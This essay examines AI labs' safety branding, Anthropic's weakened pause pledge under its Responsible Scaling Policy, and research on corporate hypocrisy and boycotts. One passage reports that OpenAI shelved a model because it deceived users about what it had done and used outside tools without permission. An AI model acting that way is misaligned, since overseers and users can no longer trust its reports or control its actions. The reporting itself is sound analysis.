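Godfrey's theory requires the audience to believe that a good deed is sincere. Critics who doubt that AI labs are sincere accuse them of safetywashing, which means presenting work or policies as safety measures to gain reputation without reducing danger much. The word comes from greenwashing, whose classic example is a hotel that saves on laundry by asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an AI company might do it. The company could choose the most convenient approach to safety, use "safety" to mean that its chatbot is polite, or publicise a safety team that has little power. If the safety label alone wins public approval, the company has less reason to do the safety work, so a reputation that protects a lab could also make it more dangerous.

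The accusation comes from people who disagree about which dangers matter. One commenter on the post complained that people worried about human extinction had been "far too placated" by the existence of safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Heidy Khlaaf's remark about a "veneer of safety" came from concern about today's chatbots. In a related academic critique, De and colleagues analysed 75 safety documents from three large AI companies and found that they spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. The documents also portrayed the companies as stewards of the technology, in a way that limited outside oversight. The study is a close reading of language, so it cannot show whether the work behind the documents reduced any danger.

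Another commenter on the forum post reasonably objected that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against people who prefer a different approach. A researcher who finds the extinction arguments weak and works on making today's models less harmful is doing safety work, but could still face the accusation. A company that only wants the reputation will look for the easiest way to get it, so evidence that a company gave something up for safety is more useful than arguments about whose safety work is real.

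### The race to the top

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei stressed the cost of Anthropic's decisions, but his main defence was the "race to the top", in which a careful lab sets standards that others copy. He wrote that this works far better if the careful lab is at the frontier, and that much of what Calvin criticised follows from that. On this theory, the computing deals and powerful models do not contradict Anthropic's mission, because they are how it gets its rivals to listen.

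The race-to-the-top theory fits awkwardly with the insurance argument. Godfrey thinks good works earn little goodwill when people see them as purely commercial, but the race to the top is supposed to show other companies that safety is good for business. The more it succeeds, the less Anthropic's safety work will look like a sacrifice.

Rivals published similar rules after Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and even CA23 accepts that the company has probably improved some of their practices. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that the similarity does not prove Anthropic's influence, since all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators. The index gives this some support, reporting that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Anthropic could reply that it campaigned for one of the laws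 behind those deadlines, and so helped create some of the pressure.

Critics answer that the standards did not hold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the revised policy, concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". The essay still gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. It denies that the change shows the company doesn't care about safety, and it prefers an open retreat to pretending that the old policy was working.

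Some people had relied on what Anthropic's staff told them. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled employees saying that they might revise the policy as they learned more, but not that it depended on other companies adopting something similar. People who trusted those employees are likely to be harder to reassure next time.

Nate Soares, who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, rejects comparison with rivals as the way to judge a lab, so even the lab ranked safest could fail his standard. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you would build it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power "to change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary.

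### Critics who depend on the lab

A lab can also escape criticism because its critics need something from it. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety led the MisAnthropic Statement, said that some safety groups backed it privately but feared for their relationships or funding. Outsiders can't check this, and as an organiser of the statement he benefits if support for it looks broad. His claim is still plausible, because safety researchers may want jobs at the lab, early access to its models, or a chance to be heard by its staff.

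The AI safety field also has financial ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two early investors in the company, are major donors to AI safety work, so some of the field's money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. More could come from Anthropic itself, since Amodei's list of costly decisions included contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. That stock would be worth about $50 billion at a market value of $1 trillion, roughly the figure Nolan gave for the company in late November. Even a small share of it could greatly increase the budgets of safety groups, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic before they have received anything.

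These ties have not silenced everyone. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose leaders attacked Anthropic just before its stock market listing. A group may also have declined to sign a statement singling out Anthropic because it considers Anthropic the least bad lab, not because it was afraid.

If Hendrycks is right, however, some of the apparent goodwill towards Anthropic is only caution. A group that keeps quiet to protect a grant still has its complaints, and it may voice them once enough others have spoken up or once its money comes from elsewhere.

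### Small lapses and large ones

Godfrey does not expect goodwill to survive clear evidence of bad character. In his view, even an excellent record of charity could not have saved Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, or its auditor Arthur Andersen, because both had broken basic ethical obligations. When a company's other conduct plainly contradicts its good works, people see those works as hypocrisy, and the company may end up worse off than if it had never done them.

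A safety-focused lab is more at risk of this than most of the companies Godfrey had in mind. If an oil company builds schools and later spills oil, the spill doesn't undo the good the schools did. An AI lab earns its goodwill by being careful with AI, so carelessness with AI counts directly against what people admired. People may accept a charitable explanation for a small lapse, such as a misleading letter that the lab soon corrects, but far fewer would look for one if its model helped someone kill thousands of people.

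In such a case, Anthropic's warnings could hurt it. Under the legal test Godfrey borrows, knowledge of the harm and recklessness each make a mind bad. A company that had always called the dangers exaggerated could at least argue that it did not foresee them. Anthropic has described them publicly for years, so it would have to show that its precautions matched its warnings.

Small lapses can also add up, even if a sympathetic observer could explain away any one of them. Nolan reports that for most of its five years Anthropic counted people working on AI safety among its closest allies, and that some prominent ones broke with it in the run-up to the listing. They did so without a catastrophe, after seeing Anthropic weaken its pledge to pause, circulate a draft bill that many of them disliked, and tell investors that it would pursue recursive self-improvement.

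## The view that punishing broken promises teaches labs to promise less

Critics who punish a lab for breaking a promise may teach other labs not to make promises. If so, the charge of hypocrisy undermines safety campaigners' own goal of getting labs to commit themselves publicly, because every campaign against a broken commitment makes the next one less attractive to companies.

### From punishment to silence

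According to this argument, most safety promises are voluntary, so a lab makes one only if it expects to gain from it. If the likely loss from being caught breaking a promise is larger than the gain, a sensible lab will stop promising, and labs that saw it punished will never start. Public standards then fall. A lab like the invented Quarry escapes this criticism because it has promised only to obey the law. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* made much the same complaint, that people were punishing Anthropic for broken promises more than they punished OpenAI "for laughing at the idea of safety".

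Suppose a lab gains B from making a promise and, if it breaks the promise, has a probability p of being exposed by critics and losing H. A lab that expects to break the promise will still make it if B − pH is more than it would get by staying silent. If B = 10, p = 0.5 and H = 30, promising yields 10 − 15 = −5 and silence yields 0, so the lab stays silent. Now suppose critics also attack labs that promise nothing, so that a silent lab loses 6. Silence then yields −6, so the lab makes the promise. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

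In the model, the lab is certain to break its promise. If the chance of that is only q, the expected loss falls to qpH. A lab with a 20% chance of breaking its word can expect 10 − 3 = 7 from promising, before subtracting the cost of keeping the promise. With these numbers, promising beats silence for any lab whose chance of breaking its word is below two-thirds. Punishment therefore mostly deters labs that would probably have broken their promises, and the public loses little when they keep quiet. This answers the argument well when labs know what they can deliver, but less well when they make promises about technology that doesn't exist yet, because an honest lab may have no idea whether its q is 20% or 80%.

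Going easier on broken promises also weakens a lab's reason to keep them. Once a lab has made a promise, the threat of exposure is a reason to keep it as long as doing so costs less than pH, or 15 in the example. If H fell to 18, even a lab certain to break its word would gain from promising (10 − 9 = 1), so critics would get more promises. But each promise would be worth less, because a lab would have reason to keep only those that cost it less than 9.

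A lab can also make a vague promise. Suppose a vague promise earns only 6, but critics have just a 10% chance of proving a breach.

| What the lab does | Payoff | Payoff if critics also punish silence |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific promise and breaks it | 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 | −5 |
| Makes a vague promise and breaks it | 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 3 |
| Stays silent | 0 | −6 |

A vague promise does best in both columns, so a lab under pressure is more likely to make its promises vague than to stop making them. Criticizing labs only for silence would not prevent this.

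### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good test because the company made an unusually specific promise and later publicly withdrew it. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding level.

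Anthropic advertised this promise. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect" of rules the company was "unilaterally adopting". As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

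The promise always had exceptions. Anthropic could revise the policy, and the 2023 text let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press the US government to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this made all its commitments conditional in principle.

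Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. It separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of a model now appeared only among the recommendations for the industry.

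Two kinds of document replaced the old commitment. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work, which the company calls "not hard commitments" but public goals that it will openly grade itself on. In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic estimates how dangerous its models are and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The reports also cover models used only internally if these pose significant extra risks. Outside review is compulsory only if a report both covers a highly capable model (roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one) and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

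Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. The contents page of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still lists commitments related to competitors.

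### Anthropic's reasons and the response

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. In remarks quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he said one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a company that stopped would probably lose its relevance as a frontier innovator. He denied that this was a U-turn.

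Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would alarm governments and other companies into acting together, but the thresholds were blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic said it could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but this would have undermined the policy's intent.

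Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old promise was also doing harm inside the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own, and that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards more adequate, than they might be. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. But a promise that gives a lab a reason to misread its own safety tests is a more serious problem than one it abandons, because outsiders depend on the same tests.

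Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but still thought Anthropic should face consequences for making it. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it should never have published, but that people who break promises should be held accountable. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones.

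If he is right, Anthropic gained from a standard it later dropped, and the criticism comes close to a charge of hypocrisy. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He said that much of the 2023 text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism. He accepted that the policy had helped somewhat with recruitment, although he thought the talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. But he rejected the claim about regulation, arguing that the voluntary commitments were meant to show that such rules could work and so make laws more likely.

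Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the new policy and warmed to it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the last option because relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to play down how much danger its own models added. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

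### Fear of exposure or competition

Competition explains most of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, a year before the public outcry over it. He most wanted to avoid a pause that could last years while rivals carried on, and Anthropic would have faced that prospect even if it had no critics. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause, although none of them now relies on a safety brand as heavily as Anthropic does. A company that mainly feared being called a hypocrite would also have been unlikely to choose a course that guaranteed headlines about abandoned promises.

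Fear of exposure probably had more influence on how and when Anthropic made the change. If breaking the promise had carried no penalty, the company could have left the text alone and ignored it later. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its AI models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He wanted to change the policy well before then, because he thought a last-moment change would encourage other labs to lower their standards too. In terms of the model, Anthropic accepted a moderate loss in February to avoid the risk of a larger one later.

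The best evidence that punishment discourages promises is Karnofsky's comment on the reaction to the change. He had always thought of the 2023 policy as a first draft, and he wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had known that people would see any loosening as dishonourable. He had helped develop the idea of such policies, so this is direct testimony about how a promise gets written, though it is also what a company under attack would like its critics to believe.

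Mowshowitz replied that people getting angry about broken commitments was "exactly the enforcement mechanism". One of Karnofsky's own original hopes was that companies would work hard on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set in public, and he expects embarrassment to help enforce the new Roadmap too. He wants critics to judge a revision on its merits and save the embarrassment for missed goals. That distinction is reasonable, but a company that is about to miss a goal can usually revise it first. Anthropic has responded to this problem by promising to "strive to avoid" lowering its goals simply because it cannot meet them.

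In February, Anthropic replaced a specific promise about what it would do with looser goals and more detailed disclosure. The looser goals fit the argument that punishment makes labs vaguer, but the disclosure does not, since its Risk Reports give critics more to check.

### Companies that hide their environmental goals

Environmental policy offers a larger set of cases. "Greenhushing" is the practice of playing down or hiding a company's environmental work, the reverse of greenwashing. In a London School of Economics blog post about their own study, researchers asked why some firms earn an environmental certification and then don't publicise it. They found one possible explanation, which is that these firms weighed the reputation they would gain from the certificate against the harm a charge of hypocrisy would do, and judged the harm too great. This is the same comparison as B against pH.

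The practice seems to be common. Grist reported that South Pole, a climate consultancy, had found that about 70% of sustainability-minded companies were deliberately hiding their climate goals, to comply with new regulations and to avoid public scrutiny. Nearly half of the sustainability representatives said communicating about their targets had become harder in the past year. South Pole feared that this silence would take pressure off big emitters that were already lagging, much as the argument about AI labs predicts.

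Fear of looking hypocritical is only one reason companies keep quiet. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* describes Australian firms that are certified carbon-neutral but often don't mention it, and notes that American companies may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits from shareholders who think green spending hurts profits. Mirko Heinle, an accounting professor interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, said that a company with specific goals can face attack from people who find them too modest and from people who oppose such goals altogether. Even a company that keeps its promises could face both kinds of attack. Surveys that count silent firms do not show how much of the silence comes from charges of hypocrisy.

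Some of the silence may even be an improvement. CleanTechnica's *Greenhushing* (2025) welcomed major companies' withdrawal of carbon neutrality claims they could not support. Similarly, Anthropic's critics and defenders largely agree that admitting the company would not pause was better than letting people rely on a promise it would not keep.

The comparison between AI labs and these firms is also imperfect. A certified firm that keeps quiet still cuts its emissions, and the certifier has a record of it. If a lab kept quiet about its safeguards, outsiders would have little evidence of them. But a safety-focused lab has more to lose by keeping quiet than most manufacturers do, since it uses its promises to attract researchers and investors as well as customers. B is larger for such a lab, so it would take a heavier penalty to silence it.

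### Ways to punish a breach without discouraging promises

One reply is that critics should attack silence as well. A watchdog could publish a table with a row for each safeguard and a column for each company, marking whether the company had kept its promise, broken it or never made one. If never promising got the worst mark, Quarry would look worse than a lab that had tried and failed. The AI Safety Index already does something like this by giving low grades to companies that publish little. But while a silent lab loses 6 in the model, a company whose staff and customers never cared about safety may lose almost nothing from a bad mark. The table would also have to mark down vague promises, or labs would fill it with them.

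Critics can also reward labs for keeping promises. *AI companies commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises labs to announce their good actions so that they get credit and other labs are more likely to follow. It also recommends making commitments that apply only if certain warning signs appear, and clearly distinguishing plans from binding commitments. If Anthropic had drawn that distinction more sharply in 2023, it would have had less to take back. Mowshowitz has written that he will publicly say he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. But kept promises are harder to notice than broken ones, and a lab can earn credit for keeping a promise to pause only if the danger arises.

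A related approach is to punish an announced change less than a concealed one. In the model, a lab that secretly breaks its promise has a 50% chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 15. A lab that announces the change is certain to be noticed, so it will prefer openness only if it would lose less than 15 by announcing. Mowshowitz seems to take this approach. He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to, and said that it should still face consequences for having made the promise. If people forgive failings that a company admits, as some experiments suggest, some of this leniency may occur without any effort from critics.

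The third remedy is to turn promises into law, so that a lab can no longer escape criticism by staying silent. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union already require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But Karnofsky thinks no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. A law that only made companies follow whatever they had published would add a legal penalty to H and give them another reason to write cautiously. To avoid this, a law would have to set a minimum standard. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, which leaves the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

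Labs' promises can also shape the law, because in Karnofsky's experience governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz thinks this counts against Karnofsky's own preference for fewer commitments, since legislators have less to copy when labs promise less. Anthropic argues that it cannot keep its stricter promises because its rivals won't match them. Williams and Freund reply that, if that is so, the company should be campaigning harder for rules that bind everyone, and they think its efforts have fallen short.

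### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI, which has a weaker safety brand than Anthropic, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision that day.

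This counts against the bleakest version of the argument, in which years of criticism teach labs to have no public standards at all. Critics had accused OpenAI of breaking its founding promises for years, yet it still held back a model that was better than its predecessors at long tasks and at writing, and explained why. It also counts against the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark, quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI companies go back on safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". Yudkowsky could recall only one exception, from DeepMind's early history.

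OpenAI had other reasons to shelve the model, though. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or acts without permission, so releasing it would also have been a commercial risk. Zeff described a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry, which would have made a bad release more embarrassing than usual. Earlier that month, Altman and Dario Amodei had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Releasing a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests would have invited a charge of hypocrisy, but nothing OpenAI has said shows that this influenced the decision.

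OpenAI's decision also required a much smaller sacrifice than the one Anthropic had promised to make. OpenAI gave up one model and, as Zeff reported, turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. Anthropic had promised to stop scaling altogether, possibly for years, if its safeguards fell behind. That decision would have depended on tests that Anthropic found too ambiguous to settle the question, whereas OpenAI only had to compare a new model with the previous one. Labs may well keep promises like OpenAI's under public pressure and still retreat from promises to stop scaling.

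## Whether firms that claim virtue are attacked more and judged more harshly

Safety branding is a weak point only if companies that claim virtue attract more attacks than others or suffer more from the same attack. If a good reputation works as insurance, they should suffer less. Researchers have tested both ideas on ordinary companies, using boycotts, share prices and lawsuits, and psychologists have tested how people judge individual hypocrites.

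### Admired companies attract boycotts

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that activists were more likely to boycott companies that had better reputations and made more claims to social responsibility. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, King and McDonnell measured those claims by counting a company's announcements of good works in the six months before a boycott.

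The two researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a company known for its virtue raises expectations, so conduct that falls short is more noticeable and does more damage. The second is that activists want publicity for their cause and can get it by targeting a famous company. Only the first explanation involves hypocrisy, and counting boycotts is not enough to distinguish between the two.

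*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) compared boycotted firms with the 500 largest public companies in the United States, using Fortune magazine's list of most admired companies to measure reputation. Its estimates imply that a company with no recent boycotts had roughly a 2% chance of being boycotted in 1990 if Fortune had not ranked it, and 15% if it was in the top tier. Companies in the lowest tier had almost the same chance as unranked ones.

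But Fortune's scores come from surveys of industry analysts and executives at similar companies, so they measure prestige in business more than virtue. Announcements of good works are closer to safety branding, but counting them shows only how often a company advertised its good deeds, not whether it broke a promise. Many of the boycotts also had little to do with promises. The most common grievances were religious, at 23%. In 1990, for example, a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows that it considered indecent.

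The data also include only boycotts that at least one national newspaper reported. Newspapers prefer to cover famous companies, so boycotts of obscure ones are more likely to be missing, which probably exaggerates the effect of reputation on the chance of being boycotted.

Other research suggests that bad conduct attracts activists too. Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, describe an earlier study of 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment, filed against 600 American firms in the 1990s. Companies with worse social records received significantly more resolutions. Shareholders who file them may care less about headlines than boycotters do, which could explain the difference.

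To reconcile these results, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists mostly target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to them, and leave the ones in the middle alone. They tested this on activists' dealings with 300 large firms over fifteen years. If the same is true of AI, critics will target both labs that answer them and labs that openly scorn them more often than labs in the middle.

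### Headlines do more damage than lost sales

A boycott can hurt a company through the market, by making it harder to earn or raise money, or through the media, by spoiling its image. King measured the two separately for 177 boycotted companies. For the market, he compared each share's return with the return to be expected from the market as a whole:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

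Here α and β describe how the share had moved with the market over a 239-day period before the boycott. King added up the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after. To measure media attention, he counted articles in five national newspapers over the next six months, leaving out those that announced the boycott.

| Fortune ranking | Two-day share return, compared with unranked firms | Further newspaper coverage, compared with unranked firms |
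|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 2.6 percentage points higher | About four times as much |
| Middle tier | 1.7 points higher | No clear difference |
| Lowest tier | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Boycotts lowered their targets' share prices by about half a percent on average, but admired companies did better than unranked ones. King attributes this to investors' trust that a prestigious company will cope. Some companies may gain at first, because a boycott can draw attention to practices that activists dislike but investors welcome, such as cheap labour.

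This protection did not last if newspapers kept writing about the boycott. Each earlier article was associated with a return about 0.7 percentage points lower the next time the story appeared. Top-tier companies received the most coverage, so they were the most likely to lose their early advantage. However, this finding rests on few articles per company, as the average company received less than one further article and none received more than six.

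The results support both views about safety branding, but at different times. A good reputation reassured investors when the news broke, and afterwards it kept the story in the papers. King thinks the coverage continued because journalists hold admired companies to a higher standard, but they may simply expect more people to read about Disney than about a toy manufacturer.

In 1997, the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney over its poor record of hiring Latino executives and questioned its commitment to Latino families. The criticism was awkward for a company that marketed itself as family-friendly. Sales held up, but as the coverage continued, the share price fell 3.5% below its expected level. Disney eventually announced it would promote eight Latinos to senior posts, and the coalition ended the boycott.

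Across all the boycotts, companies that received more coverage were more likely to concede. A high Fortune ranking had no clear effect of its own, so admired companies seem no more willing than others to give in, although they attract more of the coverage that leads companies to concede. The earlier studies King reviews estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession.

Shoppers themselves have less influence. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that media attention predicts a boycott's effectiveness better than the number of consumers it mobilises. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) reports that boycotts and protests have little effect on retailers' sales, that any effect fades within a few weeks, and that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. Graphika's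 *From Consumers to Culture Wars* reviewed 30 boycott campaigns against American companies and found that they usually damaged the companies' reputations. Financial damage typically followed only if influential accounts or sustained online attention changed consumers' or investors' behaviour.

### Attacked companies advertise more virtue

Companies often respond to a boycott by publicising unrelated good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about such works from 221 boycotted companies and compared the six months before each boycott with the six months after. They matched each company with one that activists had not boycotted but that had a similar size, the same reputation tier and a similar number of such releases.

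The boycotted companies went from an average of 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the matched companies fell from 2.6 to 2.4. A boycott raised the rate by a little over half, after adjusting for how many other press releases the companies issued. None of the new releases mentioned the boycott. They were not longer than the old ones, nor more likely to announce a donation or a larger sum. The companies seem to have been trying to dilute the bad news.

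Each further article about a boycott raised the rate of such releases by about 12%. Highly ranked companies that had already advertised their good works heavily responded less. McDonnell and King think executives at these companies believed their earlier efforts had protected them. If so, a company with a strong reputation for virtue may be slow to notice that an attack is working.

Boycotts lead companies to announce more good works, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that such announcements attract boycotts. Companies that have been boycotted before are also more likely to be boycotted again. A company with many announcements may therefore be one that activists were already pursuing, and its announcements may be partly a result of the attacks. Boycotts and announcements probably influence each other. A company that answers a charge of hypocrisy with further claims of virtue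 also gives its critics more to quote.

In *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, Amer and Bonardi (2023) examine whether companies improve their conduct when activists attack a rival. They argue that better conduct reduces the damage from a future attack but also makes a company a more attractive target. Which effect is stronger depends on how the company compares with the rest of its industry. Among the 350 largest British firms, only those in the middle of their industry's range for environmental performance responded by investing in better practices. This finding lends some support to the worry that criticism discourages the most careful companies from doing more, although it concerns what companies do rather than what they promise.

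### How people judge hypocrites

In experiments, people judge a hypocrite more harshly than someone who does the same thing without preaching against it. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that when someone condemns a behaviour, listeners take this as a sign that he avoids it himself, so a hypocrite has misled them about his character.

Their first two studies found that condemning a wrong makes a person seem moral, and does so more convincingly than directly claiming to behave well. In the third, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own morality. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes one of the experiments, in which 619 people read four scenarios online. The researchers took the results as evidence against the simpler explanations that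 people dislike hypocrites for their inconsistency, weak self-control or deliberate wrongdoing.

If these results apply to companies, safety-focused labs run a particular risk when they call their rivals reckless as well as calling themselves careful, because the hypocrites in the experiments also condemned others. Dario Amodei's comparison of competitors to tobacco companies probably earns Anthropic more trust than praising its own safety work would, but it would also make a breach look worse.

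As Effron and colleagues noted, admitting a fault can remove the penalty. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that participants saw "honest hypocrites", who make this admission, as no worse than people who did the same wrong and kept quiet. On this evidence, a lab that openly said it was racing and that racing was dangerous would be judged no more harshly than a lab like the invented Quarry that kept quiet. Anthropic is close to this position on recursive self-improvement, since its prospectus discloses both the plans and the dangers. It is further from it on the pledge to pause, because an honest hypocrite makes the admission before anyone has been misled, and people had relied on that pledge for more than two years before the company withdrew it.

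*Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, by Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, finds that people can see a company as hypocritical because its practices are deceptive or merely because it is inconsistent, and that either perception affects how they feel about the company and behave towards it. In earlier consumer experiments, participants thought a company more hypocritical if its statement of responsibility came before the conduct that contradicted it than if the statement came afterwards, and a safety-focused lab has nearly always made its statement first.

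Evidence of a selfish motive can also prompt charges of hypocrisy. *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* reports six studies of what people post when news contradicts a company's account of its good works. The studies covered news that the results were worse than the company had claimed and news that the company had an ulterior motive. Anthropic's critics have made both kinds of argument, citing its weakened pledges and the timing of its stock market listing.

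Making more modest promises may not protect labs, because people can dislike modest promises even more than hypocrisy. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert describes research in which hypocrisy about a moral rule such as honesty hurt people's reputations, but admitting that the rule has exceptions hurt them more. A lab that says it will pause only if its rivals do may therefore seem less moral than one that promises to pause whatever happens, even if neither would pause alone. That gives a lab a reason to promise too much at the start, when it is recruiting and nobody can yet check whether it will keep its word.

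These experiments are better evidence of what makes people disapprove than of how they will act on that disapproval. In most of them, participants judge a stranger or a company from a short description and have nothing at stake. An engineer choosing between job offers knows far more about the labs and has a salary to consider.

### When a good record softens the punishment

The insurance argument has more support in studies of companies that face legal trouble. Godfrey and Hansen tested the theory with Craig Merrill and found that good works protected a company's share price when they were aimed at society at large, or at groups with little direct business with the company, but not when they were aimed at trading partners.

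AI safety work can be of either kind. Making a model more reliable for paying customers serves trading partners, so investors may see it as ordinary business. Research on keeping future systems under human control, published for anyone to use, is closer to the kind that protected companies. But the study measured shareholders' reactions, and shareholders may forgive things that a lab's researchers would not.

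Courts offer a different test because they first decide whether a company is at fault and then how severely to punish it. *Order in the Court* (McDonnell and King, 2018) examines employment discrimination suits in the United States. Prestigious companies were less likely to be found liable, but those that lost received heavier punishments. The researchers argue that people expect more of a prestigious company, so they give it the benefit of the doubt while its guilt is uncertain but hold those higher expectations against it once its guilt is clear.

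The study is about prestige in general, and a company can be prestigious without having claimed to treat its workers well. Prestigious companies may also have better lawyers, who settle the weak cases and leave the serious ones for trial. It is also unclear whether a verdict does lasting harm. King told Ayshford, in *How Prestige Can Benefit Companies in Court*, that the researchers had not been able to measure how losing such suits affects a company's status later.

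Even so, the court results help explain why other studies seem to conflict. They fit Godfrey's view that goodwill helps most while the facts are unclear, as they usually are when people argue about whether a lab released a model too early. A broken written promise is easier to establish, because anyone can compare the old text with the new one. A safety brand therefore probably helps a lab when its judgement is in dispute but hurts it when the dispute is over whether it kept its promises.

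### What carries over to AI labs

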